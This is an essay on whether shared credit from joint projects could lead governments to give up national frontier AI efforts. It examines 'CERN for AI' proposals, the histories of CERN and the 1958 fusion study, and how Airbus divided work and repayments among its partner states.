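# Why pooled prestige may not transfer from open science to strategic AI

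## What pooled prestige is and why it is proposed for frontier AI

Pooled prestige is prestige from a joint project that every participating state can claim. When physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, found the Higgs boson in 2012, Italy, Denmark and Poland could each count the discovery as partly their own. Some researchers and politicians want a similar arrangement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The question is whether a government would give up a national frontier AI project in return for a share of the credit for a joint one.

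### The terms

Prestige is public recognition of an achievement, which makes others think more highly of the state credited with it. The United States earned prestige in 1969 by landing two men on the Moon. Status is a state's accepted rank among states, and prestige is only one source of it. France and Britain, for example, have status from their permanent seats on the UN Security Council, which they hold regardless of recent achievements.

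The difference matters in a joint project because all the partners can gain prestige at once, but they cannot all outrank one another. Rank is a positional good, meaning that it is worth less to its holder as others obtain it. Being first on the Moon would have been worth much less to the United States if a Soviet crew had landed the same week. A joint success therefore does not help a government outrank its partners, since they rise with it, but it can raise that government's rank relative to states outside the project. So pooled prestige should appeal most to governments that compare themselves with outsiders, as western European governments did with the two superpowers after 1945.

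A club good is a good that members can share without using it up and can withhold from outsiders, such as an encrypted television channel. Pooled prestige is close to one, since Denmark's claim to credit for discovering the Higgs boson takes little from Italy's. It is less clear whether a jointly owned AI model would be one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) classes trained models as easily shareable and non-rivalrous, meaning that one user's copy leaves everyone else's intact. It adds that access to a model is much harder to restrict than access to the chips that train it, so a joint model would stay a club good only as long as its owners kept it from leaking.

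Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, like a rocket that can carry either a weather satellite or a warhead.

### The two precedents

CERN builds and runs particle accelerators, and physicists publish what they learn from them. Governments fund it, and it has more than twenty member states, nearly all of them European. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, CERN was founded in 1954 to pool expertise and resources for fundamental research on a scale beyond any single country's means. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, treats purely public funding and a binding treaty as CERN's defining features.

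*An Airbus for AI* (2025), by Public AI, a group that promotes public AI infrastructure, proposes an AI consortium similar to Airbus. By its account, French and German leaders set up Airbus as a consortium at the end of the 1960s, with Spain and Britain joining later, because no European manufacturer could match Boeing alone. Government loans paid for much of the early development, and airlines pay for the aircraft. Airbus, which makes passenger jets, helicopters and military aircraft, is now a listed company in which the French, German and Spanish states hold minority stakes.

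### Who has an achievement to pool

In late 2026, the builders of frontier AI are mostly private American and Chinese firms. Public AI describes a frontier dominated by a few US companies and a parallel ecosystem that China is building with full state backing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of AI computing power at about 75% and cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents for a joint frontier project. Europe's usual candidate is the French company Mistral. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* (October 2026) reported that Mistral is generally seen as Europe's best chance to catch up with American and Chinese competitors. Germany had Aleph Alpha until the Canadian company Cohere bought it in April 2026, according to the newsletter article *Sovereign Compute*.

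Frontier AI is also becoming more expensive to develop. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield projects that by 2030 a single frontier training run could use tens of millions of high-end chips and five gigawatts of power, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. He concludes that this is out of reach for almost any company. It would also strain most national budgets.

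Frontier AI is an awkward case for pooling credit. CERN's founding states had physicists of standing to contribute, and the Airbus states had aircraft makers. Most middle powers (states with real resources that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI alone) have no frontier model to contribute. Such a government would often be giving up only a plan to build one, and a share in a joint success might well bring it more prestige than it could earn alone. The United States and China do have frontier models, but private firms built them and receive much of the recognition, so either government would need its companies' cooperation before it could pool anything.

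### Why anyone expects credit to help

Arguments for a joint project usually start with cost. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council, modelled on CERN, "where we can pool all of our resources". The quotation appears in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, an article by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that has campaigned for the idea.

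Countries would also get credit in return for their money. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which compares today's AI policies with earlier struggles over oil, presents AI partnerships as a way for nations to pool resources and to "validate their status as serious technological actors". Belfield writes that if someone else's project took the lead, other states would fear for their prestige as well as their security, sovereignty and prosperity.

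Ministers sometimes talk this way too. On 2 December 2026 seven European governments launched the European Future AI Initiative, a planned non-profit laboratory with announced resources of more than €1 billion (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*). Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said that the next world breakthroughs in AI must originate in Europe as well as find uses there. His statement is partly a claim to credit, but it fits equally well with technological independence, which the article quoting him, Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, also gives as a motive.

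### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

Many of these plans are called "CERN for AI", a label that covers several different proposals for a joint, publicly backed AI laboratory and a few things that are not laboratories. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has used the label since 2018 for publicly owned infrastructure and research, according to its collection of documents and press coverage, *CERN for AI*. By 2023 the label had become vague enough that Wright, in a course paper, found it unclear whether the proposals aimed at safer AI or more capable AI.

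RAND is one of two organisations that have tried to classify the proposals. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) starts from CERN's history, notes that existing descriptions overlap and compete, and reduces them to five organisational concepts. It then proposes to assess each concept with Porter's five forces, a tool from business strategy that examines an enterprise's rivals, possible new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. The tool suits the question of credit because it helps identify what a joint laboratory would have to compete with. For a government, the alternative to joining is its outside option, meaning what it could get by, for example, building alone or renting access from a leader.

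The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the label. Their purposes include creating a public counterweight to the commercial laboratories, testing safety, providing European computing capacity, and jointly building frontier models.

In Brussels, "CERN for AI" has often meant computing capacity. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen spoke of replicating CERN's success when she announced a €200 billion investment plan that included "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. Switzerland, which hosts CERN, then learned that it might be excluded. A Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, AI professors who want a single European research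 centre, object to this usage. They argue in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) that data centres spread over a continent are not enough, and they warn against diluting or repackaging the CERN idea.

Other proposals are for research on AI or research that uses it. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, wants an international effort limited to studying AI risk. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) separates two functions that the label tends to merge. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to leading systems, and an AI Safety Project would gather researchers to work on safety. The paper compares only the safety project to CERN and to ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. Other plans would use AI as a tool for ordinary science. Centre for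 Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* dismisses these as too modest. CERN itself now has a project of this kind, a physics model it is developing with Mistral.

Some proposals call for building frontier models jointly. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, would merge the existing frontier efforts into one secure and transparent civilian project, though his *My recent lecture at Berkeley* acknowledges that the term "CERN for AI" covers many other designs. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a facility that would centralise frontier training runs, with a separate agency to monitor everyone else. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* sets out a European version, controlled by member states and costing €30–35 billion over three years. Demis Hassabis, who heads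 Google DeepMind, has a looser arrangement in mind. At Davos in January 2026 he said it had always been his dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence came close, a remark that the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) lists under "A CERN for AI". But he was answering a question about companies, which can collaborate without any government giving anything up.

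The question about credit applies to plans for states to develop frontier AI jointly, because only these plans ask a government to forgo a national frontier project. A government can fund an institute for risk research, or share a data centre, and still back its own models. The European Future AI Initiative is an intermediate case. Its seven founding states are still studying whether to contribute 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years, according to Libnanews. They would presumably share any recognition from it, but nothing in the announced terms stops France from supporting Mistral.

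What members must give up also depends on who joins. A worldwide merger of the kind Brundage favours would require the United States to give up its companies' lead. The Future of Life Institute's scheme adds some compulsion, since only countries that make a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import chips in quantity, so a state that refused to join would be left with a much worse alternative. A European laboratory, or a consortium of middle powers like the one Public AI envisages, would require less of its members but would have to manage without the American companies.

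### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on shared credit has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A share of the credit for a joint achievement satisfies a government's wish for status.
2. Shared credit worked at CERN and Airbus because the technology was open and had little military value.
3. Frontier AI is partly secret and has important military uses.
4. What governments mainly want from frontier AI is security and wealth.
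5. So a share of the credit will not be enough to make a government give up a national frontier AI project.

The sceptic concedes Premise 1, perhaps too generously. If a government wants to outrank its own partners, a joint success does not achieve that.

Premise 2 fits CERN much better than Airbus. Airbus sells a product against competitors and has no reason to publish its designs, and the skills that go into an airliner are useful for military aircraft. People who work on international research share the sceptic's worry. Vaughan Turekian, a specialist in science diplomacy, doubts that the openness of CERN's collider and of ITER will carry over to AI-powered research platforms in every field. A blog post, *Science and AI-enabled research platforms* (Plawiuk, 2026), relays his argument. *New CERNs for a fractured world*, in CERN Courier, is more hopeful and calls for more organisations like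 CERN, but it lists techno-nationalism and capture by multinational companies among the obstacles.

For premise 3, the evidence on secrecy is fairly good. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes public disclosure about how companies develop AI as minimal, even for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to download and run. Mistral announced another such release in October 2026. Publishing a model lets others use it without teaching them how its makers trained it.

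Premise 4 is the hardest to check against existing scholarship. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) says states might seek control over their own AI for economic gain, competitive advantage and national power, but it offers this as a starting point for a qualitative model of strategic competition, not as a finding about any government. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* partly counts against the premise, because it interprets Canada's public spending on AI computing as, among other things, a signal that Canada is a recognised peer in the global market. The sceptic can strengthen the premise by adding that frontier AI may be winner-take-all, meaning that the first or best competitor gets most of the value. A security-minded government would then be reluctant to trade even a small chance of leading for a guaranteed share of the prestige.

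Even if every premise is granted, the argument shows only that credit is not a sufficient reason to join. Credit might still tip a government that was already close to joining on other grounds, and a joint project could provide security and income along with the credit. The argument also has a gap before it reaches AI, because premise 2 assumes that shared credit brought states into CERN and Airbus and kept them there. If they stayed for the accelerators, contracts and jobs, neither project is much evidence that credit attracts states, and a joint AI laboratory would need to copy those other benefits.

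## How CERN made credit shareable, and what it left out

CERN's founding treaty contains most of the arrangements that let each member state claim part of the credit for a discovery, beginning with the financial ones.

### From a payment to a claim

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each member's contribution on its national income, averaged over three years. Rich countries therefore pay far more than poor ones, but each member has one vote on the Council, which governs the laboratory. A state that joins late must also pay towards capital costs that the earlier members have already met, so it cannot save money by waiting for others to build the machine before joining to share the credit.

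CERN guarantees its members little else. As Frazier notes, drawing on the historian Dominique Pestre, it does not promise a government that its money will come back as spending in its own economy.

The contributions pay for a common machine. When CERN began, this was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, and Shells and Pebbles' *CERN*, an essay by a historian of the laboratory, says that no European country was willing to finance it alone. The people who run the machine work for CERN, and the convention forbids them to take instructions from any government. According to Frazier, several members mothballed their national physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to Geneva. Those countries gave up national projects to join, which makes CERN a more relevant precedent than a laboratory that members added to what they already had.

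To claim credit convincingly, a country needed its own physicists at CERN as well as a share of the bill. In the late 1950s some members could not put together a single university group in nuclear physics, and Greece and Yugoslavia could barely afford science at home. From the early 1960s CERN trained physicists in the weaker member states and lent instruments to their laboratories. Shells and Pebbles describes this as good for both sides, since CERN gained a wider network of researchers. The help also allowed more governments to point to scientists of their own who had taken part.

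CERN's convention requires that its results be "published or otherwise made generally available". Physicists elsewhere can therefore check a claimed discovery, and the papers list the participating institutes, so there is a public record of who did the work. Publication also removes a possible source of conflict, because no member can keep a valuable result for itself. But outsiders can read the papers too, so the knowledge CERN produces is not a club good. Even a little of the credit goes to outsiders, because American physicists use CERN heavily and the United States is not a member.

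The last step is a discovery that no member could have made alone. CERN physicists found the W and Z particles, which won Carlo Rubbia and Simon van der Meer the 1984 Nobel Prize, and later the Higgs boson. Since no member would have paid for the machines by itself, none can say that its partners didn't contribute. Even the United States gave up its own large collider in 1993. Frazier suggests that Congress had noticed that CERN was working on a similar one for about an eighth of the price.

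The shares of credit are not perfectly equal. Rubbia is Italian and van der Meer was Dutch, so Italy and the Netherlands had more to boast about in 1984 than Norway. That seems to have done no harm, perhaps because Norway lost nothing that a government would fight over.

All this explains how a member can claim credit, but it doesn't show that governments joined to get it. The Nobel Prize for the W and Z discoveries came thirty years after CERN's founding, which is a reason for caution about that motive.

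### Why CERN has no reactor

Under its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The clause has been there from the beginning, and the British government's treaty series, FCDO (1960), prints it in the same words. The promise was harder to make in the early 1950s than it looks today, when particle physics has so little military use.

According to the historian John Krige, writing in Physics Today (2004), high-energy physics had not yet separated from nuclear research in the late 1940s. To most people "physics" meant reactors and bombs, and governments restricted where physicists could travel and what they could tell one another. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made the US government more willing to share information with its allies, because it no longer had a near-monopoly to protect.

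In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American physicist and Nobel laureate, put a proposal to a UNESCO meeting in Florence with the approval of the US State Department. He suggested that European countries pool their money to build research centres with equipment that none could afford alone, starting with accelerators. Many Europeans assumed he meant an accelerator and a nuclear reactor. They had some reason to, because his model was Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York that nine universities shared and that was about to have both.

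Rabi wanted only the accelerator. By Krige's account, he insisted repeatedly that a reactor would ruin the collaboration. Reactors meant atomic power, in which each government had national interests to pursue. Several also had, or hoped for, a privileged atomic relationship with Washington that they would not risk. Rabi expected these concerns to outweigh any wish to pool resources.

Another reason to choose an accelerator laboratory was that it could admit Germans. The French were actively promoting a reactor project, which Krige (2005) points out in *CERN's Early History Revisited* would necessarily have excluded Germany. Allied law had barred Germans from applied nuclear physics and reactor construction since 1946.

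The convention has another safeguard, which gets less attention than the military clause. Members must help one another exchange scientific information, but a member may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. Governments could therefore belong to CERN and still keep their national atomic programmes fully secret.

This changes the sceptic's second premise, that shared credit worked at CERN because the technology was open and had little military value. The premise is true of the CERN that exists, but that was the founders' choice rather than luck. They took a field full of military and industrial interests and selected a part that governments were willing to share. Shells and Pebbles reaches the same conclusion, that the scientists involved knew nuclear energy was too sensitive and deliberately avoided it. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to do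 the same with AI, but the founders succeeded by leaving out the part that governments cared about most.

Even the basic research they kept had some military value to a country able to exploit it. Alan Waterman, who directed the US National Science Foundation, said in 1952 that America had perfected radar and the atomic bomb using discoveries made abroad. When Rabi spoke in Florence, President Truman had recently backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. Krige sees an obvious advantage for Washington in having Europeans do the open, basic research meanwhile. American scientists could also visit CERN and discreetly learn how good their Soviet colleagues were.

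A laboratory can avoid military work without preventing military use of what it publishes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) compares CERN's clause with that of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow, which declares that its results can be used only for peaceful purposes. CERN's promise concerns its own programme, which its Council can control, but it is hard to see how JINR could enforce its promise on everyone who reads its papers.

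### What the founders wanted

Krige lists three hopes for the new laboratory: to restore European physics to its "former grandeur", to reverse the loss of its best people to the United States, and to continue the integration of postwar Europe. The first comes closest to prestige. Individual governments also had their own motives.

France feared a German recovery and wanted to contain it. In May 1950, a month before the Florence meeting, its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed putting French and German coal and steel under supranational control, and Rabi's plan did something similar for a branch of physics. West Germany had only recently regained some sovereignty and was not yet even a member of UNESCO, so CERN gave its physicists a way to be accepted again by their peers abroad. The State Department wanted West Germany firmly tied to western Europe as a barrier to communism, and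 it expected American science to benefit from good European research.

Credit for founding CERN has evidently been harder to share than credit for its discoveries. Herwig Schopper, a former director general of the laboratory, thought the story of its founding should include more Europeans. In a letter printed in Physics Today's *CERN’s Early History Revisited* (2005), he wrote that Rabi had essentially summed up two earlier initiatives. One came from physicists, including Edoardo Amaldi and Pierre Auger, who believed that Europe could compete in nuclear physics only if its countries joined forces. The other came from the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont, who worked with French, British and German politicians on a plan for a laboratory where scientists from all over Europe could work together peacefully. De Rougemont told Schopper that he considered himself one of CERN's founding fathers. Krige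 answered that he had not been trying to allocate credit, only to show how CERN served American foreign policy.

None of these accounts compares prestige directly with the other motives, which would be difficult because the motives overlap. A physicist who wants Europe to catch up with America may want recognition, better experiments or a job in his own country, and a new accelerator would provide all of them. West Germany is the clearest case of a government gaining status, but that status came from membership rather than pooled prestige. West Germany gained acceptance as an equal partner as soon as it joined, long before CERN had discovered anything.

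Prestige seems to have been a supporting motive. If European governments had not cared about it, they would still have had to deal with the cost of accelerators, the emigration of physicists and the German problem. It is harder to imagine them founding CERN for prestige if each could have afforded its own accelerator and nobody had worried about Germany.

### The fusion study group of 1958

A few years after its founding, CERN considered moving into fusion research, which had obvious military connections. The episode comes close to a test of the sceptic's premise inside one organisation, because the members, staff and reputation stayed the same while the technology in question changed. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) reconstructs it from CERN's archives and British government papers.

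Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atoms. A hydrogen bomb does this explosively, and a fusion reactor would do it in a controlled way. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had worked on fusion in secret since the early 1950s, mainly for weapons. In 1958 they declassified their research on one civilian approach, which uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, or plasma, in place. CERN's managers had a practical reason to take an interest, because their first big accelerator was nearly finished and they worried that the people who had built it would leave.

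John Adams, the British engineer in charge of that accelerator, and Cornelis Bakker, CERN's director general, planned a joint study with Euratom, the atomic energy community that France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries had just set up. The study group was to recommend how Europe should pursue fusion, and one option was a common European centre.

When the proposal reached the CERN Council on 20 June 1958, the members outside Euratom vetoed it. Donald Fry, representing Britain, wanted only an informal survey. The Swiss, Greek and Scandinavian delegates asked for an amendment saying that states outside Euratom made no commitment. Britain also disliked Euratom itself. It had opposed its creation and backed the more modest European Nuclear Energy Agency, which included non-Euratom countries.

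A week later the Council accepted the British terms. The group could review the field and make recommendations, but it would do no research and its recommendations would not be binding. Euratom could send observers. H. L. Verry, an adviser to the British delegation, admitted in a confidential note that others might see the delegation's conduct as "sabotage" of what the French and Italians wanted.

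The group met three times between September 1958 and March 1959. The meetings brought together physicists from CERN and from member states with the expertise, and representatives of Euratom, the European Nuclear Energy Agency and the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission's representative was Amasa Bishop, a former head of research in the secret American fusion programme. In its report, the group recommended neither a new laboratory nor a concentration of effort. Before the Council met in May 1959, CERN's leadership advised the Council to stay out of a field with commercial and strategic significance, and in December the Council decided that CERN no longer had much to contribute. The meetings continued until 1964 as an informal network, which Adams described as "more or less a private club".

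Britain was meanwhile planning a national laboratory. In December 1958 officials recommended a separate site for the declassified fusion work, and between 1960 and 1964 the UK Atomic Energy Authority built the laboratory at Culham, near Oxford. Adams had joined the authority's advisory committee on fusion in November 1958, while chairing the European group. By August 1959 he was Culham's director-designate.

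Hof attributes the failure mainly to British opposition. On 3 July 1958, six days after the Council's decision, Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that restored their nuclear cooperation. Britain did not want to endanger its position as America's nuclear partner by sharing too much with other Europeans. It also wanted to remain Europe's leading nuclear nation and hoped to make money from civilian fusion. If she is right, Rabi's 1950 prediction came true within eight years, at the laboratory he had helped to create.

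Hof reports evidence for two other explanations. One is that the science was not ready. At a large conference in Geneva in September 1958, physicists learned that everyone's results were disappointing, including those from ZETA, Britain's best-known fusion machine. Adams argued that they should study plasma first and choose among the competing devices later. If so, Europe had no agreed fusion machine to build together, whereas it had agreed on an accelerator. The United States had not gathered its own fusion research in one laboratory either.

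Later events support this explanation. By 1970 the British authority had concluded that closer collaboration was becoming important because the next experiments would need very large equipment. In 1983 the Joint European Torus, a shared fusion experiment, began operating at Culham itself. Britain was still America's nuclear partner, so that partnership alone did not rule out a joint project, at least once magnetic fusion had been public for two decades and Britain had joined the European Community.

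But immaturity does not explain Britain's behaviour in early 1958. John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's main civilian nuclear research centre, had opposed bringing fusion into CERN as early as 1957. Verry warned of an "embarrassing precedent" in March 1958, half a year before the Geneva conference.

The other explanation, from Pestre, is that CERN returned to its mandate and put its effort into new accelerators. Patrick Blackett, the British member of its scientific committee, had objected that fusion went beyond basic research and could lead to patent disputes. Some Scandinavians feared that it would take resources from particle physics. But the mandate can explain only why CERN withdrew, not why nobody founded a separate European laboratory for fusion. CERN was also not always so strict. In the 1970s, with Adams back as director general, some of its staff looked into using accelerator beams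 for a different kind of fusion that was still partly classified.

The three explanations probably apply to different stages. British opposition made the study group weak from the start, the state of the science gave it little to recommend, and the mandate gave CERN a respectable reason to withdraw. Britain's quarrel with Euratom also makes the episode a less clear test of the effect of military value. Norway and Denmark sided with Britain, though they had no hydrogen bomb programme to protect.

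Britain had the most to contribute to a joint European fusion laboratory and was the least willing to pool its work, while France and Italy, which were behind, were the keenest. By 1958 CERN was already a model of European cooperation, and a fusion laboratory could have offered its members the same kind of shared recognition, but this had little appeal for a British government that expected to lead on its own. In Hof's account, British status was one of the reasons against joining, which is a problem for the premise that a share of the credit satisfies a government's wish for status.

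### Could the founding conditions recur?

Frazier thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, because CERN was founded in unusual circumstances. The will to create international institutions was probably at its height after the Second World War. The founders were a small group of European countries, fairly close together, with similar aims. They could state the laboratory's purpose in a sentence, and they didn't expect its work to produce weapons or profits that they might fight over.

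An international AI laboratory would need more countries than CERN did, and private companies as well. Its members would bring national ambitions. South Korea wanted to be one of the top three AI powers by 2027, and France was paying for national champions. The United States was restricting exports of AI chips to China and pressing its allies to do the same. Frazier expects governments to hold back far more from such a project than CERN's founders did. He points out that even allies such as the United States and Japan have trouble collaborating on sensitive research, because American law keeps Japanese nationals out of some of it.

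The best reply is that CERN's founders had to create some of these favourable conditions. France and West Germany were not obviously cohesive five years after the war, and communist Yugoslavia was also a founding member. Governments around 1950 could not take for granted that the link between particle collisions and weapons was weak or non-existent, as Frazier reasonably calls it today. Rabi and his European colleagues made the project acceptable by narrowing it, and someone could try to narrow an AI project in the same way.

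Frazier partly makes this point. He writes that if members could agree on a narrow mission and specific experiments, they might share more data, computing power and expertise, because each would know that its contribution would not directly serve another member's military or commercial aims.

But he is writing about research into AI risks, and his concession helps much less with a joint laboratory that builds frontier models. CERN's founders could exclude the reactor because it was a separate machine. A general-purpose model's military uses are much harder to separate from its civilian ones, since an army and a hospital can both use its ability to write software or analyse documents. Even if the laboratory refused military contracts, as CERN does, its members would still own a model with military value.

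CERN also had American support. Krige advised physicists who hoped for a world accelerator laboratory that it would have to fit the foreign policy of both the United States and Europe. In 1950 the US government had good reasons to want strong physics in Europe. It is much less clear that the US would welcome a European or middle-power laboratory built to compete with American AI companies.

### Russia and the limits of openness

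CERN's openness also depends on politics. Russia was never a member state, but it held observer status, and its institutes had worked with CERN under formal agreements since 1967. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia took part in CERN's work before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

The Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and said in June that it intended to let the cooperation agreement lapse. CERN (2023) then announced that it would end cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024. The decision applied to institutions, so Russian and Belarusian scientists could stay if they had an affiliation elsewhere, and about 90 found one in Europe or the United States. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year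 in Russian payments towards the experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million francs for planned upgrades.

The one exception was JINR, the institute in Dubna. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the Council chose not to end its agreement with the institute, although the restrictions of March 2022 remain. Existing work can continue, but the two laboratories cannot start new joint projects. JINR is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries, but critics say Russia supplies nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of CERN's main experiments, told Physics Today that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under sanctions for helping to supply the Russian military.

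Russia still had a role in another joint project, the ITER fusion reactor, in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported. Its full membership in ITER may have made it harder to remove than an observer with an expiring contract.

In spring 2023, more than a year before CERN's agreement with Russia expired, the experimental teams at CERN decided to leave the names of Russian institutes off the author lists of their papers. Physicists at those institutes can still read the papers, because CERN has to publish its results.

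## What governments shared in Airbus and in joint fighter aircraft

The governments that founded Airbus expected to recover their money from aircraft sales and to gain factory work for their own industries in the meantime, whereas CERN promises its members no financial return. The sceptic thinks governments will not pool frontier AI because they mainly want security and wealth from it. Airbus is harder than CERN to square with that view, because governments pooled their aircraft work even though they mainly wanted wealth from it.

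### An airliner no country could sell alone

The fullest account of the early negotiations is IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus* (2025), a history by Georges Ville, who supervised the programme for the French government from 1967 and later ran Airbus's finances. Ville is partisan. When Britain withdrew, he gave up whisky until a British airline ordered an Airbus, which he dates to 1999. But he helped negotiate the 1969 agreement, so he is a good source for its terms.

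Each of the three governments had an industrial problem. No European country had enough airline passengers at home to pay for the development of a modern airliner, and the French Caravelle competed with two British jets for the same few customers. West Germany's aircraft industry had done little but maintenance, subcontracting and licensed production since 1945, and a joint civil aircraft was its way back into developing aircraft. Britain wanted a buyer for a new Rolls-Royce engine because Boeing had chosen an American one for the 747.

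On 26 September 1967 the three governments agreed to pay for a design study and fixed each country's workshare, its portion of the design and production. For the airframe, France's Sud Aviation and Britain's Hawker Siddeley got 37.5% each, and a German company, Deutsche Airbus, got 25%. For the engine, Rolls-Royce got 75%, and a French and a German firm got 12.5% each. France would lead on the airframe and Britain on the engine. The governments would go ahead only if the aircraft looked likely to cost 30% less to run than the Boeing 727, win enough orders and cost under 1,800 million francs to develop, and if the division of the work was satisfactory.

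Prestige mattered to some of those involved. *Perfidious Albion?*, an article on Britain's withdrawal, describes France and Germany as eager to show off their engineering, and it cites a historian who links Airbus's success to national prestige. For West Germany, building airliners again was also a way to regain respectability. Ministers were unlikely to write such motives into a contract, so the 1967 terms cannot show how much prestige mattered, and the way Britain left is better evidence.

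### Why Britain left

The 1967 bargain broke down over the engine. Lockheed chose another Rolls-Royce engine, the RB211, for its TriStar airliner, and Rolls-Royce concentrated on that. The European design, the A300, had grown to 300 seats and needed the much larger RB207. Roger Béteille, the French engineer who ran the project, recalled that Rolls-Royce wanted almost as much for two RB207s as Lockheed was paying for three RB211s. The twin-engined A300 had fewer seats than the TriStar and could not compete at that price.

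In the spring of 1968, the French government privately decided to stop as well, but it gave Sud Aviation's new president, Henri Ziegler, six months to change its mind. Béteille already had a small team quietly working on a 250-seat version, the A300B, which could use engines that American airliner programmes were already funding. The companies presented the design in December.

In December 1968 the British minister of technology, Tony Benn, promised to judge any new proposal against "stringent economic criteria" (Hansard, *European Airbus*). In April 1969 he listed his objections to the A300B: the market was uncertain, the government might not recover its money, and the partners would not commit themselves to a European engine. He told the Commons that "aircraft are products like everything else" (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 April 1969 vol 781 cc1124-8*). When an MP warned of the political damage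 from leaving the project, Benn replied that abandoning economic criteria would be a greater political disaster. France and West Germany went ahead without Britain and signed their agreement on 29 May, inside a mock-up of the fuselage at the Paris air show.

Ville attributes Britain's conduct to duplicity. *Perfidious Albion?* is more sympathetic and points to the devaluation of the pound in 1967, spending cuts, redundancies at Hawker Siddeley and Rolls-Royce, and the cost of Concorde. On either account, Britain was comparing returns. It had a good alternative in Lockheed's engine order and perhaps another in a rival airliner, the BAC 311. In December 1970 ministers could have rejoined the A300B for an initial £30 million, or £100 million with a Rolls-Royce engine, or launched the BAC 311 for £144 million, but they did neither, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 02 December 1970 vol 807 cc1286-94*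 (1970).

France also kept a national alternative. While paying for Airbus, the French government lent Dassault, a private manufacturer, nearly half the development cost of a smaller French airliner, the Mercure. Dassault sold ten, all to one French airline, and repaid nothing from sales. France had joined the consortium without giving up its national project, which failed later for lack of customers. Airbus is therefore a weaker precedent than it appears for asking a government to give one up.

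Hawker Siddeley stayed in the project without the British government. No one else could supply a suitable wing in time, so the company put in about 152 million francs of its own and West Germany contributed another 205 million. A German government concerned mainly with winning credit for Germany would probably not have paid a British firm to design the wing.

### How the partners divided the returns

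Felix Kracht, the German engineer who allocated the work, gave each part of the aircraft to a single partner according to that partner's skills. The French built the cockpit and the centre of the fuselage and assembled the finished aircraft. The British built the wing. The Germans built most of the rest of the fuselage, the tail and the cabin fittings. Airbus kept roughly this division for later models, so each country's factories had steady work, and each country needed the others' parts to have anything to sell.

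The money came from repayable launch aid, a government loan for development that a manufacturer repays as it delivers aircraft. Under the 1969 agreement, France and West Germany advanced 2,050 million francs in equal parts. The manufacturer was to repay 0.06% of the advances on each of the first 130 aircraft, 0.17% on each of the next 20, and 0.35% on each of the last 210. Delivering all 360 would repay 84.7%, and royalties on spare parts were to cover the rest. If Airbus had sold only 150 aircraft, the governments would have recovered about 11% of their money from deliveries. They carried most of the risk, but their rule for sharing the proceeds was based on aircraft deliveries, which were easy to count.

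Britain bargained over similar terms after it rejoined at the end of the 1970s. British Aerospace, Hawker Siddeley's successor, had a 20% stake in the consortium and made the wings, according to The Independent's *Government rules out launch aid for new Airbus jet*. British Aerospace received £250 million in launch aid for the A320, which became Airbus's most successful model, and had to repay £50 million of that regardless of how many aircraft it sold, as The Spectator (1988) reported. In a later round, the company used jobs as leverage. According to FlightGlobal, it threatened to move work abroad unless the government lent it money, while privately admitting that it could have found the money elsewhere on only slightly worse terms.

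The partners also needed one company to sell the aircraft. In December 1970 they founded Airbus Industrie as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that needs no capital and makes the members jointly liable for its debts, so airlines could hold all the partners responsible. Since Deutsche Airbus had only 50 million marks of capital, the German government had to guarantee 1.5 billion marks of its borrowing. Many managers at Sud Aviation's successor, Aérospatiale, resented losing design leadership to a joint company and delayed its creation. They gave way after officials threatened to stop all government funding from January 1971.

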